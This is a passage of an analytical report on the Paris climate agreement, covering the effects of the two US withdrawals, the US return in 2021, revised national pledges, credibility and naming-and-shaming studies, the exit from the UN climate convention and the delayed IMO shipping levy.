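Sælen, Hovi and colleagues (2020), in *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement*, built a model to study whether one party's withdrawal would weaken cooperation among the rest. Its 162 simulated parties, counting the European Union as one, submit pledges every five years, review each other's performance and hold global stocktakes. Each party starts with the emissions cut implied by its first NDC. It then adds an amount that depends on what others have pledged and delivered, giving more weight to large emitters and to parties that have met their pledges.

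How much a party adds to its own effort depends on a reciprocity parameter between 0 and 1. At 0.5, a party that sees the others' average effort rise by one percentage point raises its own by half a point. As a simplified example, suppose each country would cut its emissions by 2 points per period on its own, all countries trust each other's promises, and the United States counts for a tenth of the world average.

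| Reciprocity | Others' cut if the US takes part equally | Others' cut if the US cuts nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 points | 2 points |
| 0.5 | 4 points | 3.6 points |
| 0.9 | 20 points | 10.5 points |

Strong reciprocity produces much larger emissions cuts because each country's effort encourages the rest. If one large party leaves, the others' cuts fall by nearly half, but they are still about five times as large as they would be with no reciprocity.

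Sælen and colleagues ran their full model with more than a million combinations of settings. They compared a United States that stayed in the agreement with one that began cutting emissions four years late, after a single Trump term, or ten years late, after two consecutive terms. With no reciprocity, the delay had little effect on world emissions. With reciprocity at 0.9 and the other settings also favourable, a ten-year American delay postponed when world emissions reached zero by about ten years. In a similar run, the delay at first affected mostly US emissions, but after about 20 years it had a larger effect on other countries' emissions.

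Few combinations of settings limited warming to 2°C, whether or not the United States left. When countries never weakened a pledge, 0.64% of the runs stayed within that limit without a US exit, 0.33% with a one-term exit and 0.12% with a two-term exit. These percentages are not probabilities, because nobody knows which settings are realistic. To compensate for each Trump term, every other country would have to increase its cuts by more than one extra percentage point per five-year period, and countries would have to meet their pledges almost every time.

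The model's main weakness is that nobody has measured the reciprocity parameter. Sælen and colleagues also excluded negative values, under which countries would cut less when others cut more, as in standard free-riding theory. In Gabbatiss's article, the political scientist Sylvia Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen objected that governments respond at least as much to domestic politics as to each other. Levin thought that American states and cities might prevent the worst scenarios. Sælen replied that even large local cuts might not reassure other governments, which would find them hard to track if they were not part of an NDC.

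Urpelainen and Van de Graaf in effect argued that reciprocity played almost no role under Paris. Governments had chosen their own targets for domestic reasons, such as air pollution, energy security and hopes of building clean industries, and an American exit changed none of these. The price of solar panels had also fallen by more than 60% between 2009 and 2016. Pickering and colleagues agreed that domestic motives made Paris sturdier than Kyoto, but noted that before 2015 the large economies had still wanted assurances from one another, including bilateral deals between the United States and both China and India. Governments that cared only about domestic benefits would have had little need for such deals.

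Pickering and colleagues therefore expected reluctant countries to stay in Paris and do less. They noted that only 3.5% of multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004 had lost any member, though those that did had lost eight on average. They reasoned that a country would be criticized for leaving but would face almost no consequences for staying and missing its target. They named Australia as a likely example, because the American retreat would help the members of parliament who opposed stronger climate policy. In August 2018 a revolt by such members forced Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull to drop a plan to write an emission target into law, and he lost his job within days. His successor kept Australia in Paris. This fits the forecast well, but Turnbull's party had fought over climate policy for a decade and might have removed him even without the American retreat.

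### Whether a hostile government does more harm inside

Some scholars doubted that keeping the United States in the agreement was worth the effort. Shortly before Trump's decision, Kemp argued in *Better out than in* that a hostile American government could do more damage as a member, a case he also made to general readers in The Conversation's *The world will be better off if Trump withdraws*. He expected the United States to miss its target and cut climate finance whether it stayed or left. If other governments then did less, he argued, they would be reacting to its domestic policies, not its legal status. But only a member could obstruct the talks on the Paris rulebook, the detailed rules for carrying out the agreement, which governments meant to finish in 2018. Because the parties decide by consensus, the United States would have a veto if it stayed.

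Kemp also hoped that a US exit would provoke Europe and China into making a stronger joint pledge and taxing carbon-intensive American imports. He cited as a precedent the response to President Bush's rejection of the Kyoto Protocol, when he said other countries rallied and strengthened the protocol's rules at Marrakesh. That account is generous, because Russia nearly doubled the forest credits it could claim in those talks. Pickering and colleagues add that no party raised its Kyoto target to make up for the American absence.

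Bordoff (2017) accepted that Trump's domestic policies would have reduced American climate action anyway, but argued that leaving the agreement did further harm by weakening US leadership and the prospects for more ambitious pledges. In the Duck of Minerva forum, Thomas Hale of Oxford noted that the United States had often pushed for strict reporting rules, and argued that its retreat would make it harder to win over countries that resisted them.

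Because of the delay in Article 28, Kemp's preferred outcome could not happen in time unless the United States also left the UNFCCC. The United States was still a full party when governments adopted most of the rulebook at Katowice in December 2018. American diplomats did not wreck the talks. One of them co-led the negotiations on reporting rules with a Chinese colleague, and the parties agreed on common rules for rich and poor countries, which the United States had long wanted. The dispute that prevented agreement on carbon trading was mainly with Brazil.

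Kemp described a danger that the United States would use its membership to ruin the rules. This did not happen, although the US delegation joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to "welcome" a major scientific report on 1.5°C of warming. Kemp may have underestimated how far career diplomats would continue existing policy while the White House paid little attention. A government determined to obstruct the talks could have done much more harm. By the end of 2020, Europe and China had neither made a joint pledge nor taxed American imports.

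### What voters thought

Contagion could also work through public opinion, if voters resent paying for emission cuts while other countries do nothing. In *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer tested this with 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States. Each person chose five times between two imaginary climate agreements, which differed at random in household cost, legal force, membership and other features. Most participants first read about changes in coal use, either in their own country alone or in their own and others, while a control group read nothing.

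People in both countries preferred agreements with more members and more of the large emitters, and Americans especially wanted China included. Learning that other countries were burning more coal had little effect on their choices. News of rising British coal use reduced acceptance of the most popular agreement by 12 percentage points, but acceptance stayed above 75%. Americans who read that Chinese coal use had increased wanted even more to include China. The Chinese participants hardly reacted to information about other countries.

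This is some evidence for low reciprocity, at least among the public, but weaker evidence about an American exit. People chose between two agreements, so the results show which design they preferred more clearly than whether they still wanted their government to act. Coal also pollutes the air locally, which gives people a reason to burn less of it whatever others do. American coal use was falling at the time, so it is a poor proxy for an American failure. Most Chinese participants also misread the information about their own country's coal use, although excluding them did not significantly change the results.

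Tingley and Tomz (2019), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, studied how a country's own pledge affects its voters. In late 2018 they asked 2,230 Americans to imagine that the United States had either joined Paris in 2021 and pledged to cut emissions by 25% within ten years, or refused to join. Participants then compared three policies: a 25% cut costing the average household $32 a month, a 10% cut costing $10 a month, and no action. Another 1,248 people read about pledges of 10% or 30%.

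| Share of people preferring | No pledge | 10% pledge | 25% pledge | 30% pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% cut to no action | 64% | 76% | 78% | 69% |
| 25% cut to 10% cut | 36% | 28% | 65% | 57% |
| 10% cut to no action | 74% | 84% | 75% | 71% |

A matching pledge raised support for the 25% cut over the 10% cut from a minority to a clear majority. Among Republicans, support for the 25% cut over no action rose from 46% to 66%. When another version raised the cost of the larger cut to $128 a month, the pledge still increased support for that cut over no action by 14 points. But a weak pledge made people less willing to exceed it, which is a concern for a treaty that lets governments pledge as little as they choose.

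A government that leaves may therefore lose public support for emissions cuts at home as well as influence abroad. The experiment probably overstates this effect, because participants who read about a pledge also saw a reminder beside each policy of whether it would honour or violate that pledge. Real voters seldom get such reminders. The scenarios also combined joining Paris with making a pledge, so the results cannot separate the effect of membership from that of the pledge. No participant read about a country that joined and then left, as the United States did.

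### Which forecasts the years to 2020 could test

Hale wrote on the day of the announcement that Trump had "launched a massive natural experiment" on whether countries cooperate when a large one free-rides. He expected nearly all countries to carry out their existing pledges and thought the next round of pledges, due in 2020, would be the harder test.

The clearest result is that no other government followed the United States out of the agreement, though others had three and a half years to do so. Urpelainen and Van de Graaf, Kemp, and Pickering and colleagues had all thought a chain of exits unlikely. This was a fair test of their forecast but not a demanding one, because staying in requires so little of governments.

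The withdrawal's effect on pledges was much harder to judge. By the end of 2020 only 75 parties, with about 30% of world emissions, had submitted new or updated NDCs. The pandemic might have weakened some pledges, since it occupied governments and delayed the conference at which they were expected to present stronger targets. Several of the largest promises, including China's, came in the last four months of the year, when many governments could already imagine a different American president, and the hope that the US would return might have strengthened them.

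Emissions data were an even weaker test of the forecasts. World carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels fell by about 5% in 2020, and American greenhouse gas emissions by about 10%, because people travelled and produced less. Larch and Wanner's results were for 2030 and for a United States with no climate policy, but the country was about to rejoin the agreement with one. In Sælen and colleagues' model, the 2020 pledges affect emissions only from 2026, and much of the contagion comes later. Sælen told Gabbatiss that the effect would be easier to estimate once there were data on new pledges and on emissions after 2020.

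## 2021 to 2024: the US return and the first round of stronger pledges

President Biden accepted the Paris Agreement again on 20 January 2021 in a one-sentence document, which the White House published as *Paris Climate Agreement* (2021). The acceptance took effect 30 days later, on 19 February, according to UN Climate Change's *UN Welcomes US Announcement to Rejoin Paris Agreement* (2021). No other government had to consent, and the United States faced no penalty for having left.

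António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that day that the American absence had "weakened the whole" (Saudi Gazette, *Guterres lauds 'day of hope' as US officially rejoins Paris climate accord*, 2021). The obvious gaps were the American pledge and American money.

### What the United States brought back

In April 2021 Biden invited other leaders to a climate summit and promised to cut US emissions by 50 to 52% from their 2005 level by 2030 (White House's *President Biden Sets 2030 Greenhouse Gas Pollution Reduction Target* (2021)). The World Resources Institute, a research group in Washington, called this significantly higher than the earlier pledge of 26 to 28% by 2025. The new target allowed five more years, but continuing at the old pledge's average pace would have cut emissions by only about 34% by 2030. Even if the US met the old target in 2025, the new one required almost as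 large a cut over the next five years as the old one had required over twenty.

The main policy for reaching the US pledge was the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, which offered an estimated $400 billion, largely in tax credits for clean energy and electric vehicles. Carbon Brief's *How the Inflation Reduction Act narrows the gap to US climate goals* (2023) compared the results of several energy models. The models projected that 2030 emissions would be 25 to 31% below the 2005 level without the law and 33 to 40% below with it. Even the best result fell ten percentage points short of the pledge. No Republican voted for the law, so its future depended on the next elections.

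Biden promised to raise climate finance for developing countries to more than $11 billion a year by 2024. That year, the White House announced in *President Biden Marks Historic Climate Legacy with Trip to Brazil's Amazon Rainforest* that the US had reached this level, up from $1.5 billion in 2021. Nearly half came from two agencies that finance investments and exports. Congress had appropriated less than a tenth of the promised sum, according to *How the U.S. Can Still Meet Its Global Climate Finance Pledges* by NRDC, an American environmental group. The administration therefore met its promise mostly with money that a later president could redirect without asking Congress.

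### What a 30-day return does to credibility

Climate policy suffers from what economists call time inconsistency, meaning that a government may have good reasons to promise something now and good reasons to abandon it later. Sprinz (2026) identifies this as a central theme of research on long-term climate policy in *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy*. One remedy is a commitment device, which the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott defined in 1977 as an arrangement that makes changing policy rules "a difficult and time-consuming process" (quoted by GSDRC, a research service on international development).

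The Paris Agreement is a weak commitment device for a country whose presidents serve four-year terms. Rejoining restarted the three-year wait before the United States could give notice of withdrawal under Article 28, which the United Nations quoted in its notice of the second US withdrawal. The United States therefore could not give notice again until 19 February 2024, eleven months before the next inauguration. A president who rejoins on the first day in office cannot give notice for most of the term, but a successor can do so immediately and leave a year later.

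A slower re-entry process would probably not have helped. If rejoining had taken three years, the United States would have stayed outside the agreement until 2024, and the delay would have penalized the government that wanted to cooperate. A government determined to leave has little reason to care how hard it will be for its successor to return. A longer wait might deter an undecided government, but it would also keep a large emitter out after its voters had changed their minds.

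A pledge's credibility has to come mainly from inside the country. Researchers at the London School of Economics listed eight things that make a pledge believable, including capable public bodies, a record of keeping past commitments and "no history of policy reversal". The United States could not meet the last condition, however quickly it rejoined the agreement. Policy reversals matter to a company planning a power line or a steel plant because it must earn back its investment over decades. In December 2024, after Biden's party had lost the election, his administration filed a still tougher target for 2035, but few governments can have expected the next president to pursue it.

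### How much stronger the new pledges were

Most parties submitted updated NDCs between 2020 and 2022. Japan raised its emissions reduction target from 26% to 46%, among the largest increases, and several other big emitters also strengthened their targets.

| Party | First pledge | Updated pledge |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | At least 40% below 1990 by 2030 | At least 55% |
| Canada | 30% below 2005 by 2030 | 40 to 45% |
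| Australia | 26 to 28% below 2005 by 2030 | 43% |
| China | CO2 per unit of output 60 to 65% below 2005 by 2030 | More than 65% |
| India | Emissions per unit of output 33 to 35% below 2005 by 2030 | 45% |

The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2023 that the updated pledges, if countries carried them out, would cut annual emissions in 2030 by about 5 billion tonnes (range 1.8 to 8.2 billion) compared with the first pledges. That was roughly 9% of world emissions at the time. Emissions in 2030 would still be 14 billion tonnes above a path that keeps warming below 2°C, and 22 billion above a path for 1.5°C. On these figures, the updated pledges would close about a quarter of the original gap to 2°C and less than a fifth of the gap to 1.5°C.

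Longer-term promises made the outlook seem better. Tibrewal, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent framework to assess the revision of climate pledges*, calculated that warming would reach about 1.96°C by 2100 if every country met the unconditional part of its pledge. A second method gave 2.14°C. Both results also assume that countries keep their methane promises and reach net zero emissions on schedule, mostly around mid-century. If they all reached net zero ten years late, warming would be 0.1°C higher.

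The American return seems to have encouraged some of these increases. Canada and Japan announced their new targets at Biden's April summit, and South Korea promised there to strengthen its own. This fits Sælen and colleagues' model, in which countries respond to each other's efforts. But new pledges were due in any case, and Japan had already promised net zero the previous October. The European Commission had proposed the 55% target in September 2020, before the American election. Domestic elections explain the changes in Australia and Brazil better than American actions do. Australia raised its target in 2022 after a change of government, and Brazil's new government in 2023 reversed the weakening that its predecessor had introduced through a revised baseline.

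### The first global stocktake

When the parties completed the first stocktake in Dubai in December 2023, they agreed that full delivery of the latest NDCs would limit warming to 2.1 to 2.8°C, whereas some projections before Paris had pointed to 4°C. They also accepted that the NDCs would bring emissions in 2030 only about 2% below their 2019 level, or 5% if poorer countries received the help that parts of their pledges depended on, compared with the 43% cut required for a path to 1.5°C.

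The COP28 decision called on countries to triple the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030, double the rate of improvement in energy efficiency and begin "transitioning away from fossil fuels" in energy systems. The United States and China had jointly supported the renewables goal a few weeks earlier, so the US return had at least restored a way for the two largest emitters to agree on language before a COP.

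The decision also asked governments to revisit their 2030 targets within about a year, before submitting targets for 2035. Hardly any government strengthened its 2030 target in that time.

### Which pledges the experts believed

A pledge is worth little if nobody expects the government to carry it out. In *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022) asked people who had registered for COPs to rate how ambitious and how credible various countries' pledges were. Respondents were asked to rate ambition relative to a country's economic strength, not to what the temperature goal requires. The sample was 829 negotiators and scientists from over 150 countries, according to Bloomberg's *The Most Ambitious Climate Plans Are Also the Most Credible* (2022).

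In UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?*, the most ambitious pledges were also rated the most credible. Europe ranked first on both measures, followed by China, Australia, South Africa and India. The United States and Brazil ranked last on credibility, and only Saudi Arabia scored lower than them on ambition. The quality of a country's political institutions explained more of the variation in credibility than any other factor. The costs and benefits of cutting emissions had no significant effect, which is hard to reconcile with the free-riding models.

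Victor's team argues in Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility* that the survey results contradict the common fear that governments will make ambitious voluntary pledges they don't intend to keep. The results are evidence against that fear, but the survey measured opinions, and respondents who think well of a government may rate its pledge as both bold and believable. China's good score may partly reflect an easy target. Bloomberg went further and reported that bold voluntary pledges are more credible than modest binding ones, but the survey could not show this because it compared voluntary pledges only with each other.

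The survey also did not measure how other countries reacted to the American return, because the team finished it in 2020, when Trump was president and the old US pledge still stood. Lumkowsky told Inside Climate News, for *Is the Paris Agreement Working?*, that the US might score a bit higher under Biden. Dannenberg was less hopeful even after the Inflation Reduction Act had passed, saying, "You don't know who will be the next president". Victor blamed the low US rating on "flip flopping from Obama to Trump to Biden", and re-entry, though it undid the withdrawal, was another such reversal.

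### Naming and shaming

Because the Paris Agreement has no penalties, its reporting rules matter mainly if they expose governments to criticism. In a survey of more than 800 COP registrants, 77% supported using the reports to compare countries' efforts, and 57% expected such naming and shaming to substantially affect their own country's policy. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, those who expected the most from it tended to come from democracies with good institutions and a worried public. They expected it to have the least effect in countries without strong democratic institutions, such as China. Naming and shaming may therefore help keep willing governments to their pledges without changing what unwilling ones do.

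An experiment on American voters suggests the same thing. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022), Tingley and Tomz asked 2,884 people to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25%. Participants read what the government did next, and half also read that many foreign countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

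| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with it |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Without foreign criticism, a government gained only 9 points of approval by keeping its whole promise instead of a fifth of it. If foreigners criticised it only when it fell short, it gained about 30. The criticism made no difference when the government did nothing, since few people approved of that anyway. Criticism is therefore a poor way to press a government that has abandoned its pledge. An apology reduced the damage to a government that made a partial effort from 22 points to 8. The experiment measured how people react after hearing the criticism, but many voters would never hear it.

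Governments at the COPs have been reluctant to let anyone apply this pressure officially. Gupta and van Deursen (2025), in *Making transparent the accountability deficit in the global climate regime*, followed what happened to a 2023 UN report, based on developed countries' own figures, which showed that none of them was on track for its 2030 target under the policies then in place. Developing countries tried to have the parties act on the report in Dubai, in Bonn the following June and in Baku that November. Each time, developed countries objected that the figures were out of date or that quoting them would be selective, and the parties postponed the matter. The stocktake only "notes" that developed countries had fallen short before 2020 and gives no figure.

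This was one report under the older reporting rules, and Gupta and van Deursen leave open whether the common system under Paris will work differently. Every country now reports, so rich governments may want to use the reports against large developing countries. Still, it is a bad sign that the countries that most experts considered responsive to shame, including European ones, helped keep the numbers out of the decision. Campaigners and journalists can use the same reports without anyone's permission and are probably more effective critics than governments.

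### Did Paris change what countries did?

A country's carbon dioxide emissions equal its population times its output per person times its carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide it emits per dollar of output. Jitong Jiang, Skylar Shi and Adrian Raftery used this identity in a 2025 study to compare the years after Paris with forecasts built on data up to 2015. Carbon intensity fell by 3.1% a year after the agreement, compared with 1.1% before it and the roughly 4% implied by the pledges, according to the University of Washington's *The Paris Agreement is working but not well enough* (2025). Emissions still rose by almost 1% a year, so world output must have grown by about 4%. China's emissions rose even though its carbon intensity fell by 36%.

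If carbon intensity had kept falling at its earlier rate while output grew as it did, emissions in 2024 would have been about a fifth higher. This large improvement had only a small effect on projected warming. The Royal Statistical Society's *Did the Paris Climate Agreement work?* reports that the central projection for 2100 fell from 2.6 to 2.4°C, although the chance of exceeding 3°C fell from 26% to 9%.

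Raftery told his university that efforts under Paris "did change the course of things". In Springer Nature Communities' *Did the Paris Climate Agreement Work?*, he wrote more cautiously that the data are consistent with an effect of the agreement but cannot establish one. The second statement is better supported, because carbon intensity also falls when an economy grows through services that use little energy, whatever its climate policy.

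Supporters of the agreement often cite a much bigger improvement, from 4°C of projected warming before Paris to below 3°C now. AEI's *Reassessing the World's Climate Victories*, from a conservative US think tank, disputes that the treaty deserves the credit. Much of the apparent fall comes from the starting point. The 4°C projections assumed that coal use would keep growing strongly, whereas Jiang, Shi and Raftery's method gives 2.6°C from the data available in 2015. Measured from 2.6°C, at most 0.2°C of the improvement can be credited to Paris.

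Cheap technology is the obvious rival explanation for that 0.2°C. Solar panel and battery prices were already falling steeply before the agreement, largely because of German subsidies and Chinese manufacturing. Canary Media's *The Inflation Reduction Act will drive down emissions. But how much?* describes how low prices were pushing American utilities towards wind and solar even before the 2022 tax credits. The experts in Victor's survey also said that governments outside the rich countries made and kept pledges largely to reduce air pollution and grow their economies. Governments with those motives would have built a good deal of solar power without a treaty.

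The best reply is that prices fall partly because governments create demand. Victor's team compares the process to a rolling snowball, in which credible pledges attract investment, investment makes technology cheaper, and cheaper technology makes the next pledge easier. The consultancy Rhodium Group estimated that each tonne of emissions the Inflation Reduction Act cut in the US could lead to cuts of another 2.4 to 2.9 tonnes abroad by making technology cheaper, according to figures cited by Carbon Brief. Paris also gave governments a common aim to write into their own laws. Tibrewal and colleagues count 93 countries with long-term targets for carbon or greenhouse gas neutrality by December 2023, up from very few in 2015. If such targets led companies to build factories sooner, the treaty is responsible for some of the fall in prices since 2015.

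Nobody can yet say how much difference the Paris Agreement has made. Researchers studying the Kyoto Protocol could compare countries with and without targets, but almost every country joined Paris, so there is no similar comparison group. The United States under Trump is a poor comparison because many states kept their climate policies and cheap gas continued to displace coal. The agreement probably had the most effect in places such as the European Union, where governments already wanted to act and could turn a pledge into law. It affected solar panel prices only to the extent that those governments bought more panels than they otherwise would have.

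## 2025 and 2026: the second US withdrawal, and the exit from the UN climate convention

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed an executive order, *Putting America First in International Environmental Agreements* (Federal Register, 2025), that directed the US ambassador to the UN to give notice that the US was leaving the Paris Agreement. The order also cancelled President Biden's plan for international climate finance. In his first term Trump had to wait until November 2019 to give notice, but this time the UN received it within a week.

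The order stated that the United States would consider itself out of the agreement immediately. Under Article 28 it remained a party for another year, but it largely stopped acting as one. According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, the government sent no delegation to UN climate meetings in 2025, stopped paying its share of the UNFCCC's budget and failed to file the emissions report that the convention requires.

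| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Executive order to leave Paris and end climate finance |
| 27 January 2025 | Notice of withdrawal from Paris |
| 7 January 2026 | Memorandum on leaving 66 organisations and treaties |
| 8 January 2026 | Exit from the Green Climate Fund |
| 27 January 2026 | Withdrawal from Paris takes effect |
| 27 February 2026 | Notice of withdrawal from the UNFCCC |
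| 27 February 2027 | Withdrawal from the UNFCCC takes effect |

In February 2025, Trump ordered a review of every international organisation and treaty to which the United States belonged, and the memorandum followed that review. It covers 31 UN bodies and 35 other organisations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The full list, in *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), includes the UNFCCC, the IPCC, the International Renewable Energy Agency and the Pacific islands' environment programme.

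For UN bodies, the memorandum defined withdrawal as ceasing to participate or pay, "to the extent permitted by law". Sue Biniaz, a former US climate negotiator, and Jean Galbraith, a law professor, pointed out in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* that this definition did not quite commit the government to leaving the treaty. The government removed that doubt seven weeks later, when it gave formal notice of withdrawal.

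### What leaving the convention adds

The UNFCCC gives its parties a vote at the COP, and because the parties decide by consensus, any large party can hold up a decision. It also requires them to report their emissions and requires rich countries to help pay for climate action in poorer ones. Every member of the UN had joined. If nobody else leaves, the United States will be the only UN member outside the convention, according to a February 2026 article in Resources, a magazine on environmental economics. It could still attend the COP as an observer, without a vote.

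Several specialists expected the exit to change little in practice. The French negotiator Paul Watkinson told Carbon Brief that the United States had in some ways already suspended its participation. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher who studies the negotiations, said that losing one of 196 members would not make climate cooperation collapse, though it might have ten years earlier.

The end of American reporting may matter because pledge and review depends on knowing what large countries emit. Robbie Andrew, who compiles emissions data at the Norwegian institute CICERO, said that outsiders could get close to the official figures for carbon dioxide from energy if the US government kept publishing its energy statistics. Agriculture, forests and the other greenhouse gases are much harder to estimate from outside.

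The second exit matters more than the first mainly because it extends to the UNFCCC, and only parties to that convention may join the Paris Agreement. In 2021 Biden brought the United States back into the agreement by submitting one document and waiting 30 days. The next president who wants to return will have to rejoin the convention first, and American lawyers disagree about whether that requires the Senate's approval.

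Trump's first administration stayed in the convention and kept its diplomats in the talks, where the United States had long brokered compromises between other countries. Biniaz told Carbon Brief that losing this broker might make agreement harder for everyone else. Jake Schmidt of NRDC expected the opposite, since Trump's officials "would have only messed things up". Both could be right, because the second administration would probably not have sent anyone to broker compromises. Resources suggests that a later government will find it less attractive to return if the parties take decisions that Americans dislike while the United States is away.

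### A longer absence, with less to come back to

The first exit lasted 107 days, but the second will last more than three years. If a new president applied to rejoin both treaties immediately after taking office on 20 January 2029, the United States would be back in the UNFCCC that April and, after another 30 days, in the Paris Agreement in May. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, also give 120 days for rejoining both. By that May, the United States would have been outside the Paris Agreement for about 1,200 days and missed at least three COPs and the second global stocktake, due in 2028. It would be back in time for the NDCs due in 2030.

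The government has also removed much of the law that a president who rejoined the agreement would need to carry out a pledge. The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate pollutants that endanger public health or welfare. In 2009, after the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases could count as such pollutants, the EPA found that they did. This "endangerment finding" supported federal limits on emissions from cars and power plants. The EPA repealed it in February 2026. Congress had already cut short many of the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits in July 2025.

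In *Trump withdraws from UN Framework Convention; ends illusion we'll always have Paris*, CEI, a free-market think tank that has opposed the climate treaties since the early 1990s, welcomes the repeal as a third way of leaving Paris. CEI argues that if the courts uphold the repeal, no later administration could make a credible pledge without first adopting and defending a new finding. That overstates the obstacle, because Congress could pass new laws or restore the tax credits, and states can act without Congress. Still, a president could rejoin Paris in four months but might need years to reinstate the regulations.

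When it proposed the repeal, the EPA argued that even eliminating all emissions from American vehicles would have no measurable effect on the climate. A 2025 article in Resources replied that American road vehicles emit over a billion tonnes a year, and that only a handful of countries emit more from all sources. Nearly every government could make the EPA's argument about its own emissions.

Trump's first administration withheld money from the Green Climate Fund. His second cancelled $4 billion in unpaid pledges, then left the fund and gave up its seat on the board. The E&E News report *Senate Republicans shrug off Trump UN climate withdrawals* dates the decision to leave the fund to the day after the memorandum. The United States also left a partnership to help South Africa close coal-fired power stations.

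The climate institutions lost smaller sums that are easier to replace. The United States typically contributed about 22% of the UNFCCC's core budget, and the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists promised to cover the gap. It had also provided around 30% of the voluntary funding the IPCC had ever received, about $67 million, but paid nothing in 2025. Donors can keep a secretariat running on such amounts, but they are much less likely to replace the $11 billion a year in climate finance that the Biden administration reported in 2024.

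### The shipping levy

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, is not among the 66 bodies on Trump's list. The United States stayed in and used threats against other members to stop a climate measure there.

Ships produce about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and the IMO aims to bring those emissions to net zero by around 2050. In April 2025 its members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16, after the American delegation walked out. Unlike an NDC, the framework would be binding. It would limit the emissions from each unit of energy a ship uses and charge ships that exceed the limits.

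The draft has a strict limit and a looser one. Emissions between the two would initially cost $100 a tonne, and emissions above the looser limit $380. If a ship emitted 10,000 tonnes in a year, and the limits for the energy it used were 8,500 and 9,500 tonnes, it would pay $100,000 for the 1,000 tonnes between the limits and $190,000 for the 500 tonnes above the looser one. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries clean up their shipping.

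Governments were due to adopt the framework that October. In August, four US cabinet secretaries, including Rubio and Lutnick, called it a global carbon tax on Americans in their *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*. They warned other members that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" if it passed. By October, the United States was threatening countries that supported the levy with sanctions, visa restrictions and port fees, according to Gibson's *Trump's words aren't stopping China, Brazil and many other countries*. Carbon Brief also lists tariffs.

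On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year and won by 57 votes to 49. Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, reported that Russia, China and the big oil exporters voted for the delay and EU countries voted against it, though Greece and Cyprus, which have large merchant fleets, were among the 21 abstentions. The motion would have failed if four countries had switched from yes to no. Some of the 57, including China, had voted for the framework in April, according to Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025).

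The threats probably changed enough votes to matter, since the margin was small and several governments reversed themselves within six months, but nobody has shown how many. Saudi Arabia and Russia needed no persuading, and shipowners had commercial reasons to lobby against the levy. The framework also needed a two-thirds majority to be adopted, so it might have failed even without the adjournment.

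IMO (2025) announced that the session would reconvene in twelve months and that members would work towards consensus in the meantime. In September 2026 the framework still seemed to be holding. Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that it had emerged largely intact from another attempt by the United States and oil producers to weaken it.

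It did not survive the next meeting in that form. When members met in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026, they never reconvened the adoption session. They agreed instead on an outline for a new text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes as weaker in several ways:

- A single limit would replace the two, splitting again at some later date, and the outline gives no figures for it.
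- Shipowners could invest in projects that cut shipping emissions instead of paying into the fund, and could earn a return on the investment. Saudi Arabia and Iraq were among the countries behind this idea.
- The rules would take effect in 2029 instead of 2027, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

The United States had proposed a voluntary reward scheme in place of a mandatory charge. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that negotiations in April 2027 will deal with the new text, not the framework members approved in 2025. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, saying a divided membership would find it harder to write and apply the detailed rules. Yet most countries still supported the core of the original design, according to the World Resources Institute's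 *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). Tuvalu's minister, Simon Kofe, said his country might take the issue to the International Court of Justice (ABC News, *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, 2026).

### Leaving and obstructing

A government that leaves an agreement withdraws its own effort and money. If it also obstructs, it makes other countries' efforts more expensive. The theory that shallow agreements survive an exit covers only governments that leave without obstructing. In the earlier ten-country example, each country gains 1 by making its cheap cut, whatever the others do. If the country that left threatens a penalty of 1.5 against any country that makes the cut, each of the others would lose 0.5 by continuing, so all of them stop.

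Kemp's argument for keeping a hostile United States out of the Paris Agreement holds for obstruction by veto, but not for sanctions, tariffs and visa bans. The United States can use those just as effectively from outside the agreement, because they depend on the size of its economy.

The Paris Agreement is harder to obstruct with such threats than the shipping levy was. The levy needed a collective decision at the IMO, so opponents could stop it by changing a few votes. Under Paris, each party sets its own NDC, so an obstructing government would have to press nearly two hundred parties one by one, and a party that gave in could weaken only its own pledge. The United States also has less reason to try, because another country's NDC costs American companies little, whereas the levy would have charged American ships.

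### Whether a later president can rejoin

President George H. W. Bush ratified the UNFCCC in October 1992, six days after the Senate consented without opposition. In his *Statement on Signing the Instrument of Ratification* (1992), he noted that the United States was the first industrialised country to ratify it. The US Constitution has a procedure for approving treaties but none for leaving them.

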